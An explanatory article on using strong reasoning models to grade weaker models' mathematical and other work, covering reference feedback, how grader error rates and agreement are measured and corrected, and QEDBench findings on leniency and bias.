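# Strong reasoning models as graders of weaker models' work: reference feedback, its validation and its limits

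## What does it mean for one AI model to grade another?

Model grading means using one AI model to assess another's work. That work can be nearly anything a language model can write, such as a mathematical proof, a computer program or a medical answer. Developers tend to use a strong reasoning model for grading, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The model that produced the work is called the solver (or "student" in some papers), and it tends to be weaker or cheaper. A grader (also commonly called a "judge" or "verifier") assigns a score or a pass, while a critic writes out what is wrong. One reasoning model often does both in the same reply.

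Developers use model graders mainly because expert reading is slow. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) needed more than 1,000 hours from 48 experts to mark some 1,300 university-level proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof. Research mathematics is even harder to keep up with. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 released 722 AI-generated papers in 372 groups. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took computation equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust a grader on whether those arguments hold. The others need a competent reader, and OpenAI concedes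 in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which accompanied an earlier batch of research-level proofs, that correctness at that level is hard to establish without expert review.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, do not think machine checking is the answer to this. They agree that human attention is finite and that machines can produce more proofs than people can read. But they hold that a theorem should be believed only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. On that view, a grader's pass cannot replace human reading.

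Model grading is nonetheless widespread. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rely on it heavily. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, describes model-based "autograders" as a common replacement for human raters, who are expensive and hard to scale. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, has 48,562 separate marking criteria, and a model-based grader decides whether responses meet them (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). Developers also use graders to filter training data, keeping the answers that score well and training the next model on them.

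Graders can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and an automatic score shifts it towards the better ones. If an answer is a number or a program, simple software can often score it. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual substitute, in which a model judges the answer on each explicit criterion in a marking scheme (or "rubric") and the training software combines the judgments into one number. In code review, the grader decides whether code is accepted. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines committees of models that accept a piece of generated database code only if every member approves it. Individual researchers use AI graders too. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model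 before posting them.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using models to grade chatbots, and it popularised the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). Reasoning models have been used as graders since late 2024, when *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested early ones, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, as critics of mathematical solutions. Some newer graders, like those catalogued in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), retrieve evidence or run tests before they decide.

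### One wrong step, from answer to revision

One ProcessBench problem asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solver, a small open model named Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correctly used the fact that cosine repeats every 360 degrees to get cos 568° = cos 208°. To find an angle no larger than 180, it then used the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is wrong because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. This turned cos 208° into cos(−28°). The solver then correctly noted that cosine takes the same value at −28° and 28°, which leads to n = 28. The valid rule, cos θ = cos(360° − θ), gives n = 360 − 208 = 152. A calculator confirms this, since cos 568° and cos 152° are both about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88.

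A developer might give the problem and this solution to a strong reasoning model and ask for a mark out of ten, with reasons. The grader might return a 2, with comments that the third step relies on cos θ = cos(180° − θ), that the two sides have opposite signs, and that subtracting from 360° would repair the step. The developer's software would then pass these comments to the solver with the original question and answer, and the solver would write a new solution whose final answer is 152.

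The mark is a verdict, the remarks are a critique, and the fresh solution is a revision. These are worth separating because a good verdict can come with a bad critique, and a good critique can come with a bad revision. In the imagined exchange all three are good, so calling them all "feedback" loses nothing.

Suppose the grader had given the same mark of 2 but justified it by wrongly claiming that 568 − 360 is not 208. The verdict would still match the ground truth, which is the correct verdict as determined by experts, tests or machine-checked proof rather than by the grader under study. Scoring the grader on verdicts alone would count this as a success, even though the critique names an error that does not exist and a solver that followed it would change a correct step. Detecting the problem requires meta-verification, which checks whether the errors named in the critique exist and whether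 they justify the mark.

A revision can also fail when the critique is entirely right. The solver might adopt the correct rule, cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), but drop the minus sign a line later and get 28 again, or it might acknowledge the mistake and repeat its old answer. A solver may also reach 152 after a worthless critique, simply because it had another try. So a good revision counts in a critique's favour only to the extent that it beats the retry baseline, which is the improvement the solver makes from further attempts with no feedback.

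*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds these distinctions into a benchmark for critics. It compares a critic's numerical scores with human scores and evaluates the text of its critiques separately. For mathematics and code, it tests whether a corrected answer is right. It also has models rate other models' critiques. A model could do well on any one of these measures and poorly on the others.

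A single model could also do much of this by criticising its own answer. *RealCritic* (2025) calls this "self-critique" and uses "cross-critique" for comment on another model's work. The difference matters because a model checking its own answer has the same knowledge and biases that produced it. If Qwen2-7B-Instruct uses the false cosine rule when solving a problem, it may well use it again when checking the answer.

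### What a verdict can be about

Verdicts come in several forms. In their 2023 chatbot study, Zheng and colleagues distinguish scoring a single answer from comparing two, where the grader picks the better one or declares a tie. Gonzalez and colleagues' experts graded on a six-level scale from 0 to 1, on which a fundamental logical failure earns 0.25 and a lapse in exposition earns 0.9.

ProcessBench requires something between a verdict and a critique. The critic must output the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right, and need not explain its answer. Zheng and colleagues ask for the earliest error because the status of later steps is open to dispute. In the cosine problem, the solver's remark that cosine takes the same value at −28° and 28° is true, but it continues a line of reasoning that has already gone wrong. Two careful experts could disagree about whether to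 mark that step wrong, but they should agree that the rule just before it is false.

A verdict may also cover the final answer alone or the whole argument. A solver that subtracted 56 from 208 for no reason would get 152, the correct answer. A grader told to check only the result should pass that solution, and a grader told to check the reasoning should fail it. Two graders with different instructions can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same solution without either making a mistake.

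### Two senses of reference feedback

Reference feedback is a strong model's grade or critique that people treat as the standard. The phrase covers two quite different uses.

A strong model's feedback can serve as a reference for scoring other critiques. Lan and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, a strong model at the time, draft a reference critique of each answer, which human experts then reviewed and revised. GPT-4 scored other critiques from 1 to 10 by comparing them with the reference, whose score was fixed at 8. Strong models' grades can also be used to train a grader. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models grade the same response against the same rubric, and the researchers reward a smaller grader for matching the median score on each criterion.

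The other use is guidance, as when the solver of the cosine problem reads the critique and tries again. *Feedback Friction* (2025) studies this arrangement and treats the quality of the guidance and the solver's readiness to use it as separate targets for improvement. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback that redirects a single attempt without changing the model from feedback that training builds into the model permanently. Its example is a coding agent, a model that repairs software by itself. The agent writes a fix, runs the tests, reads the error messages, criticises its own work and revises, but none of this alters the model. If developers later train the model on the successful and failed attempts, the same feedback affects every task it does afterwards.

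A reference critique used as a standard has to be complete as well as correct. If it overlooks a real flaw, a better critic that finds the flaw may lose marks for it, and the measurement then favours critics that miss the same flaws as the strong model. A critique used as guidance can be partial, since pointing out the false cosine rule is enough and a list of every stylistic weakness would only distract the solver. But unlike a standard, guidance has to be usable by the particular solver that receives it. A terse remark that the reflection is invalid might be enough for an expert but no help to a small model.

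### Graders that see the answer and graders that do not

Reference feedback can be confused with a reference solution, which is a worked answer, believed correct, that a developer includes in the grader's instructions. The solution is an input to grading, while the feedback is an output. Zheng and colleagues (2023) call grading with a reference solution "reference-guided grading".

A grader given the correct answer, 152, can reject an answer of 28 by comparing the two numbers, without understanding trigonometry. Without the correct answer, it must solve the problem itself or check each step of the solution, and if it makes the solver's mistake about cosines, it will confidently pass the solution. The correct answer does not show where the error is, so a grader that has it can give a correct verdict and then guess at the critique. A full worked solution helps more, but the grader may then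 penalise a valid argument for taking a different route. Gonzalez and colleagues explicitly told their human experts to give such arguments full credit.

Human graders also find it harder to mark work without a reference solution. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find errors in finished solutions, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and the researchers ended up giving them reference solutions. A new research problem has no reference solution, so a grader that performs well when it can see the answer has shown its ability at a different and easier task than grading work on that problem.

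### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

A grader's false acceptance rate is the share of flawed answers that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of sound answers that it fails. Gonzalez and colleagues call these the leniency rate and the harshness rate. If the grader gives scores, calculating either rate requires a cut-off for passing, which in QEDBench is a score of 0.9 or more.

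One overall figure is not enough to describe a grader's accuracy. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are sound and 40 are flawed, and that a grader passes 57 of the sound ones and 10 of the flawed ones. Its false rejection rate is 3 in 60, or 5%, and its false acceptance rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. It agrees with the ground truth on 87 of the 100 answers, which is a respectable total, but you can't tell from that total that it errs much more often on flawed work. A grader that passed everything without reading it would agree on 60 of the 100, with a false acceptance rate of 100%.

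How much harm each error does depends on the use. In code review, a false acceptance lets a bug through, and a false rejection wastes a programmer's time. In filtering, false acceptances end up in the training data, and their number depends on the solver as well as the grader. With the figures above, the grader accepts 67 answers, of which 10 (about 15%) are flawed. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, graded 200 answers from a much weaker solver, and only 20 were sound, it would accept 19 sound answers and 45 flawed ones, so about 70% of the accepted answers would be flawed.

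## How is a grader checked for validity?

The two error rates were given in the last example, but for a real grader someone has to measure them by comparing its verdicts with more trustworthy ones.

That comparison tests the grader's validity, which is whether it gives the right grade. Reliability is whether it gives the same grade when given the same input again. A grader that failed every answer would be perfectly reliable but wrong about every correct answer. Reliability is also much easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right grade. A developer can run the grader twice on the same answers and count the verdicts that change. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed 8% of its verdicts at temperature 1, a setting that adds considerable randomness to the output.

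### The procedure

Validation starts with a sample of the answers that the grader will have to grade. Most developers sample at random, which avoids systematic error in the result. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead draws 20 random subsets, checks how closely the grader agrees with other models on each, and sends experts the subset where that agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. This reduced the number of expert labels needed by 32.5% compared with random selection. The method estimates correlations between the grader's scores and the experts', and it assumes that models disagree with each other in roughly the way they disagree with people. If all the models miss the same kind of error, the chosen subset could fail to reveal it.

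The experts then grade the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, since reading a confident critique may incline them to agree with it. Preferably, they also should not know which solver wrote each answer. Experts make mistakes too, so Gonzalez and colleagues assigned each problem to two independent experts where they could and had a third settle disagreements.

Using a model instead of human experts to label test items saves money but weakens the validity check. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of code-quality grading, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Most of the agreement figure therefore measures how well one model agrees with another, which the researchers call a real weakness. If both models overlooked the same kind of bug, they would still agree closely.

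The developer uses the expert labels to sort the answers into four groups: sound and passed, sound and failed, flawed and passed, and flawed and failed. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed answers that the grader passed, so only flawed answers help to measure it. Validation therefore needs more expert labels than it first appears. If only 5% of a strong solver's answers are flawed, 200 expert labels will yield about ten flawed answers, far too few to measure the rate.

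These checks have to be repeated for each domain and each solver. In QEDBench, the grader DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs in complex analysis 0.14 below the experts on a 0-to-1 scale, but as much as 0.20 above them in another field. A developer who validated it on complex analysis alone would have concluded that it was too harsh.

### A worked example

Across all fields, Gonzalez and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 39.6% and a false rejection rate of 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3. The experts judged 67.7% of the proofs sound. These figures give the following counts per 1,000 proofs.

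| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 594 | 83 | 677 |
| Flawed | 128 | 195 | 323 |
| Total | 722 | 278 | 1,000 |

The grader passes 72.2% of the proofs, the same pass rate that Gonzalez and colleagues report. It agrees with the experts on 789 proofs (594 sound and 195 flawed), or about 79%. Of the 722 proofs it passes, 128 are flawed, or about 18%. Of the 278 it fails, 83 are sound, or about 30%.

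Some of that 79% would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts the part to be expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Here both would pass a proof with probability 0.677 × 0.722 = 0.489, and both would fail it with probability 0.323 × 0.278 = 0.090, so they would agree about 58% of the time. Kappa is then (0.789 − 0.578) ÷ (1 − 0.578), or about 0.50, which means the grader's agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. A grader that passed every proof without reading it would have a kappa of zero.

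The grader misjudges 21% of the proofs, but its pass rate is only 4.5 points too high because most of its errors cancel out. It wrongly passes 128 proofs and wrongly fails 83, so only the difference of 45 affects the pass rate. If about 76% of the proofs had been sound, the same grader's errors would have cancelled exactly and its pass rate would have been correct.

Because false acceptances and false rejections cancel in the pass rate, the worse of two graders can look better. Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the grader best aligned with the human pass rate, ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, which passed 74.1%. But GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors of both kinds. It accepted slightly fewer flawed proofs (38.0%), and its pass rate implies that it also rejected fewer sound ones (about 8.7%). DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closer to the human one because its additional false rejections offset more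 of its false acceptances.

High agreement does not guarantee that a grader ranks models correctly either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that a grader with 85% agreement can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further assumptions, it can be trusted to order two models only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart. They also tested a grader that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. For ranking, having errors that affect all models equally matters more than having few errors.

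#### The same grader with a weaker solver

Suppose that DeepSeek-V3 grades 1,000 proofs from a weaker solver, of which only 200 are sound, and that its error rates stay the same. It passes 175 of the sound proofs and 317 of the flawed ones. About 64% of the proofs it passes are now flawed, compared with 18% before. The reported pass rate is 49%, although only 20% of the proofs are sound. Kappa falls to about 0.31 even though the grader's error rates haven't changed, which is a good reason to publish both error rates alongside kappa.

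However, the assumption of unchanged error rates is doubtful, because a false acceptance rate is an average over the flaws a particular solver tends to produce. Gonzalez and colleagues found many proofs with a sound structure and one subtle but fatal gap. A weaker solver may make cruder mistakes that are easier to catch. If the grader passed only 20% of the weaker solver's flawed proofs, 48% of the proofs it passed would be flawed, instead of 64%.

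Other differences could push the rate up. Two of the QEDBench graders, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, so they might pass more bad proofs from a solver that uses polished notation. The solver may also make the same mistakes as the grader. Dorner and colleagues consider a grader that marks multiple-choice answers against its own. When both models are wrong, the grader correctly fails the solver's answer if they chose different options, but passes it if they chose the same one. These effects can't be predicted from the solver's overall strength, so the error rates have to be measured again.

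### Consistent graders can be biased

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the most extensive check of common validation practice. It tested 21 models from nine providers as graders, collecting about 541,000 judgments in which a grader compared two answers from one of three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred in a chat, JudgeBench records which is objectively correct, and RewardBench records which its compilers marked as better.

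On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points for every grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, agreed with the experts 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation, cannot account for the whole gap. If three outcomes (first answer, second answer, tie) are equally likely, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. Raw agreement leaves out comparisons the experts called ties, whereas kappa appears to include them, so a grader that handles ties badly loses points only on kappa. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was about 10 points. That is a better guide to what chance alone contributes, at least for graders that agree with the labels about 90% of the time.

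The benchmarks also ranked the graders differently. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Part of this is noise, because all 21 graders fell within 14 points of kappa on MT-Bench, so tiny differences moved a model several places. On JudgeBench they were spread over 60 points. The benchmarks also measure different skills, and a model can be good at predicting which answer people will like but poor at telling which one is correct. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on every benchmark.

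Repeating a test cannot reveal an error that the grader makes every time, so a reliable grader can still be biased. Norman and colleagues measured reliability by repeating the same comparisons at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, and position bias by presenting each pair in both orders. An unbiased grader should favour the first answer half the time, because each answer appears first once. Qwen 3 8B was the most reliable grader, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself, but it also had the worst position bias, favouring one position about 69% of the time. Swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern.

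Norman and colleagues recommend that developers report kappa, swap positions, repeat each judgment at least three times, use at least two benchmarks of different kinds, and look for position bias in any grader whose reliability exceeds 0.95. These are sensible minimum checks, but good results on two public benchmarks do not replace expert labels from the developer's own domain. The study is also limited evidence about reasoning models, because the researchers switched off or minimised reasoning in most models that had it to keep the conditions comparable. A grader that works through the problem first could have quite different error rates.

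### Altering an answer in a known way

Another kind of test needs fewer expert labels. The developer edits an answer and checks whether the grade changes as it should. Inserting a false step into a sound proof should lower the grade, while only adding blank lines should leave it the same.

The Judge Reliability Harness, by Dev and colleagues, is a free software library that automates checks of a grader's validity. In one test, a model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the marking criteria but keeps its topic and structure. Other tests change only the spacing and indentation, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter with the same content. Another submits identical copies of an answer. People can review the altered answers before the grader sees them.

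Dev and colleagues tested four graders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. When the rewriting should have reversed the verdict, the graders gave the expected verdict on average only 50% of the time on FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse and public safety, and 63% of the time on HarmBench, a benchmark about harmful content. Layout changes caused more trouble than paraphrases on HarmBench and a set of student essays, but paraphrases caused more on FORTRESS.

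These percentages are rough because most tests used only about ten items. A grader that gets 7 out of 10 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Dev and colleagues count how often the grader gives the expected grade, not how often its grade changes, so a grader that always marks essays one point too low would fail the layout test even if the layout had no effect on it. Isolating the effect of a change requires comparing the grader's verdicts on the same answer before and after the change.

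The altered answers also need checking. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, the software edited records of an agent's actions to make them break the rules. Human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records, largely because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. Without these corrections, some graders would have lost marks for correctly passing a record that was still acceptable.

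Deliberately altering answers is a more informative test for a suspected bias than measuring a correlation. A grader that gives long answers higher scores may be biased, or the long answers may be better. In one collection of summaries examined in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores, and correcting the grader for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. A tester can separate the two explanations by lengthening an answer without adding content and checking whether its score rises.

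Good results in a stress test on safety verdicts evidently do not mean that a model grades mathematics well. Llama 4 Maverick had the best average on both safety benchmarks in Dev and colleagues' tests, but in QEDBench it accepted 74.8% of the flawed proofs, the highest false acceptance rate of any grader tested.

### Recovering the true pass rate

Once a developer knows a grader's error rates, simple algebra can correct its average. The observed pass rate consists of the sound answers that the grader rightly passes and the flawed ones that it wrongly passes. Solving for the share of sound answers gives

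true pass rate = (observed pass rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

For DeepSeek-V3 in QEDBench, the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives (0.722 − 0.396) ÷ (1 − 0.123 − 0.396) = 0.326 ÷ 0.481, or about 0.68, which matches the experts. For the imagined weaker solver, it gives (0.492 − 0.396) ÷ 0.481, or 0.20, which is also correct.

The formula works only if the error rates hold for this solver and domain and the grader does better than chance. If the two error rates add up to 1, the grader passes sound and flawed answers equally often, so the formula's denominator is zero and the verdicts contain no information about whether an answer is sound.

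The formula also needs fairly exact error rates. If experts label 100 QEDBench proofs, about 32 will be flawed, and a false acceptance rate estimated from those 32 could easily be off by 9 points. Using 31% instead of 39.6% in the formula gives a true pass rate of 32% for the weaker solver, while using 48% gives 3%. To estimate the false acceptance rate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, experts would have to label about 1,140 proofs, which would take about 850 hours at QEDBench's pace.

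*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for developers who know a grader's error rates only within bounds. It uses a small set of answers labelled by both experts and the grader, and a much larger set labelled only by the grader. The method estimates the solver's failure rate and the grader's two error rates by finding the combination that makes all the observed labels most probable. It considers only grader error rates inside intervals calculated from the small set. For instance, if the grader passed 13 of 32 flawed proofs, the method would restrict the false acceptance rate to between roughly 32% and 51%. With ten times as many labels, the interval would narrow to about 37% to 43%.

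The bounds keep the search from drifting to implausible values when expert labels are scarce, but they may slightly bias the estimate. If they exclude the true error rate, collecting more data will not remove the bias. Very wide bounds have no effect. Shen and colleagues analyze this trade-off for the simpler case in which the developer fixes each error rate at a single value. Slightly wrong values still improve the estimate when data are scarce but make it worse when data are plentiful. When failures are rare, a wrong false rejection rate distorts the estimate most, because it applies to every sound answer and nearly all the answers are sound.

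In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, fell by up to about 5% and 16%, a modest gain. The method handles only pass-or-fail verdicts. Shen and colleagues have not proved that it works when the bounds come from the same labels as the estimate, although it did in their experiments.

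Such corrections fix an average but don't identify which answers are flawed. That may be enough for a benchmark, but a developer who uses DeepSeek-V3 to filter training data will still get the 128 flawed proofs.

### How many expert labels can a grader save?

Every correction described above still depends on expert labels. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many of them a grader can replace.

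In this set-up, each answer is either sound or flawed, each verdict is a pass or a fail, and the developer wants to estimate the share of a solver's answers that are sound. Experts label a random sample, and the developer can collect unlimited verdicts from the grader. The estimation method must be unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples. The grader's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the solver's answers are sound, an assumption meant to describe an older model grading a newer and better one. Under these conditions, even unlimited verdicts can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

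The first of the proof's two parts uses a known technique called prediction-powered inference, which averages the grader's verdicts over a large pool of answers and then subtracts the grader's average error, as measured on the expert-labelled sample. With the QEDBench figures, this means subtracting the 4.5 points by which the grader is too generous from the pass rate of 72.2%. The large pool adds almost no uncertainty, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the 4.5 points. This uncertainty is small if the grader's verdicts closely match the truth.

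With the best weighting of the two data sources, the fraction of expert labels saved equals the square of the correlation between verdicts and truth. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can save more, using the Cramér–Rao bound, which sets a minimum for the uncertainty of any unbiased estimate.

Dorner and colleagues find that when the grader is no more accurate than the solver, that squared correlation never exceeds one half, however the grader's errors are divided between false acceptances and false rejections. It is highest when the grader never passes a flawed answer and is exactly as accurate as the solver.

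Suppose that 90 of a solver's 100 answers are sound and that the grader judges 90 of the 100 correctly, with all ten of its errors being false rejections. Every answer it passes is sound, but only ten of the 20 it fails are flawed. The squared correlation is 0.44, so the grader can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most 44%. As both accuracies rise together towards 100%, this limit approaches 50%. A very good solver makes few mistakes, and they are hard to identify when the grader makes at least as many of its own.

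Real graders do worse than this ideal one. DeepSeek-V3 in QEDBench does not meet the theorem's last assumption, since it agreed with the experts on 79% of the proofs and only 68% were sound. The relation between correlation and saving still holds. The counts in the table give a squared correlation of about 0.25, so DeepSeek-V3's verdicts could replace about a quarter of the expert labels.

The 50% limit on the saving in labels rises when the grader is much stronger than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit is 75% if the grader makes half as many errors as the solver, and 95% if it makes a tenth as many. The savings in their experiments fell well short of these limits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the leading models of 2024 saved more than half of the labels only when they graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Savings can also exceed the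 50% limit if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if the developer has enough data to train a specialised grader. The limit does not apply to methods that accept a little bias, such as that of Shen and colleagues.

A weak solver is not enough, though, because the grader must also grade that solver's work accurately. For the imagined solver with 20% sound proofs, DeepSeek-V3's error rates give a squared correlation of only 0.15, so experts would still have to supply about 85% of the labels.

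## How closely do reasoning models' grades match those of experts?

A grader that only has to compare an answer with a known correct one agrees with human markers about as often as they agree with each other. If it has to judge a chain of reasoning, it still agrees with experts on most answers but passes too many flawed ones.

The leading models of spring 2026 still did not fully match expert graders. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 200 Olympiad proofs along with reference solutions. Their pass-or-fail verdicts matched the experts' on 85.5% and 84.0% of the proofs, and most of their mistakes were passing proofs that the experts had failed. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, used proofs with planted errors, and no grader came as close to the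 experts' grades as the experts came to each other's. Stronger models released since then may grade better.

### University-level proofs

The fullest comparison with experts is QEDBench, which Gonzalez and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. Its 272 proof problems come from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams and cover ten fields of mathematics. The researchers reworded every problem so that solvers could not simply recall a published solution. GPT-5 Pro, o3-deep-research, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 each attempted every problem. Seven models and the 48 experts then graded the proofs.

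Each problem had its own marking scheme, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked, and the experts revised until it matched how they would mark the problem. The graders read the scheme and the proof, then first replied with only a score. They explained the score afterwards, so writing the explanation could not help them find a mistake.

Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that does not reason at length before answering, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7% and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best grader overall. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69, where 1 would be perfect, and differed from theirs by 0.13 on average, almost the gap between the score for a proof with a minor error (0.75) and the lowest passing score (0.9). It still passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs.

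Some of the graders' mistakes were serious. One problem in abstract algebra asked for a proof of a false statement. Several solvers submitted proofs anyway, one of which falsely claimed that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain. The experts gave such proofs 0 or 0.25, but nearly every grader gave them 0.9. GPT-5.2 Pro also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several answers that contained only the problem and an error message, because the solver had failed to produce text. Its stated reason was that the answers had no mathematical content but deserved some credit for their formatting. These scores are too low to count as false acceptances, but they raise the average.

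In other cases the grader found the flaw and gave a generous score anyway. An analysis problem asked for a function that belongs to one particular space of functions and to no other space in the same family. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly pointed out that a solver's function also belonged to many of the others, which defeats the purpose of the problem, but still gave the proof 0.5. Gonzalez and colleagues saw the same thing when they let graders write an analysis before or after the verdict. The graders often described a serious flaw and still gave a passing or nearly passing score. Part of the problem for these graders is deciding how heavily to penalize a flaw.

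### Why the same grader looks lenient in one field and harsh in another

The graders were most lenient in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 above the experts on average and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 above. Some were too harsh in complex analysis, where Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 below the experts and DeepSeek-V3 was about as far below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that graders reward combinatorial arguments for looking rigorous. They think that in complex analysis, experts accept proofs that skip routine steps in standard calculations, whereas graders mark them down.

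At least part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that the solvers did much worse in combinatorics than in fields with standard methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a pass rate of 27.3% in combinatorics and 100% in differential equations. A grader errs by passing flawed proofs or failing sound ones, so it will tend to look lenient in a field where most proofs are flawed and harsh in one where most are sound.

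DeepSeek-V3's overall error rates (39.6% false acceptances and 12.3% false rejections) are enough to produce this reversal. In a field where 40% of the proofs are sound, a grader with those rates would pass 59%, 19 points too many. In a field where 90% are sound, it would pass 83%, 7 points too few. It would look lenient in the first field and harsh in the second even though its error rates were the same in both. Finding out whether graders really treat the fields differently would require comparing both error rates field by field.

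The result for complex analysis may also rest on few problems. Gonzalez and colleagues searched the internet for published solutions and could confidently classify 214 of their 272 problems. Only six of those 214 were in complex analysis.

A similar pattern appears between solvers in *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory. GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length, graded the answers, and three experts marked them independently. GPT-4o agreed moderately with each expert (kappa 0.48 to 0.51). For GPT-5, a strong solver, GPT-4o and the experts reported nearly the same accuracy, 82% and 81%. The gap was larger for Mistral Large 3, at 27% from GPT-4o and 12% from the experts, and for Llama 3.3 70B, at 9% and 0%. The weaker solvers produced more flawed answers, so GPT-4o had more chances to pass one by mistake. The pattern did not hold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without special prompting,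 which GPT-4o and the experts both put at 9%.

### Typesetting and stricter instructions

Gonzalez and colleagues report correlations of 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick between a proof's score and how densely it used LaTeX, the markup in which mathematicians write formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its scores were the closest to the experts', so they should have shown the correlation too if the densely typeset proofs had been better. The other two graders therefore probably gave higher scores for appearance. But a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores, so this cannot be the main reason that Llama 4 Maverick passed three quarters of the flawed proofs.

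The researchers tested whether a stricter marking scheme would correct lenient grading. For each problem, they prepared a second scheme that told graders to penalise advanced theorems that a student on the course could not use without proof. This barely changed the grades. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts went from 0.69 to 0.67 and its average error from 0.13 to 0.14. Its false acceptance rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, and its false rejection rate rose from about 8.7% to 11.0%. The table shows how all seven graders compared with the experts under the stricter scheme.

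| Grader | Agreement on pass or fail | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.7% | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6% | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5% | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4 | 80.6% | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9% | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9% | 72.1% | 3.4% |

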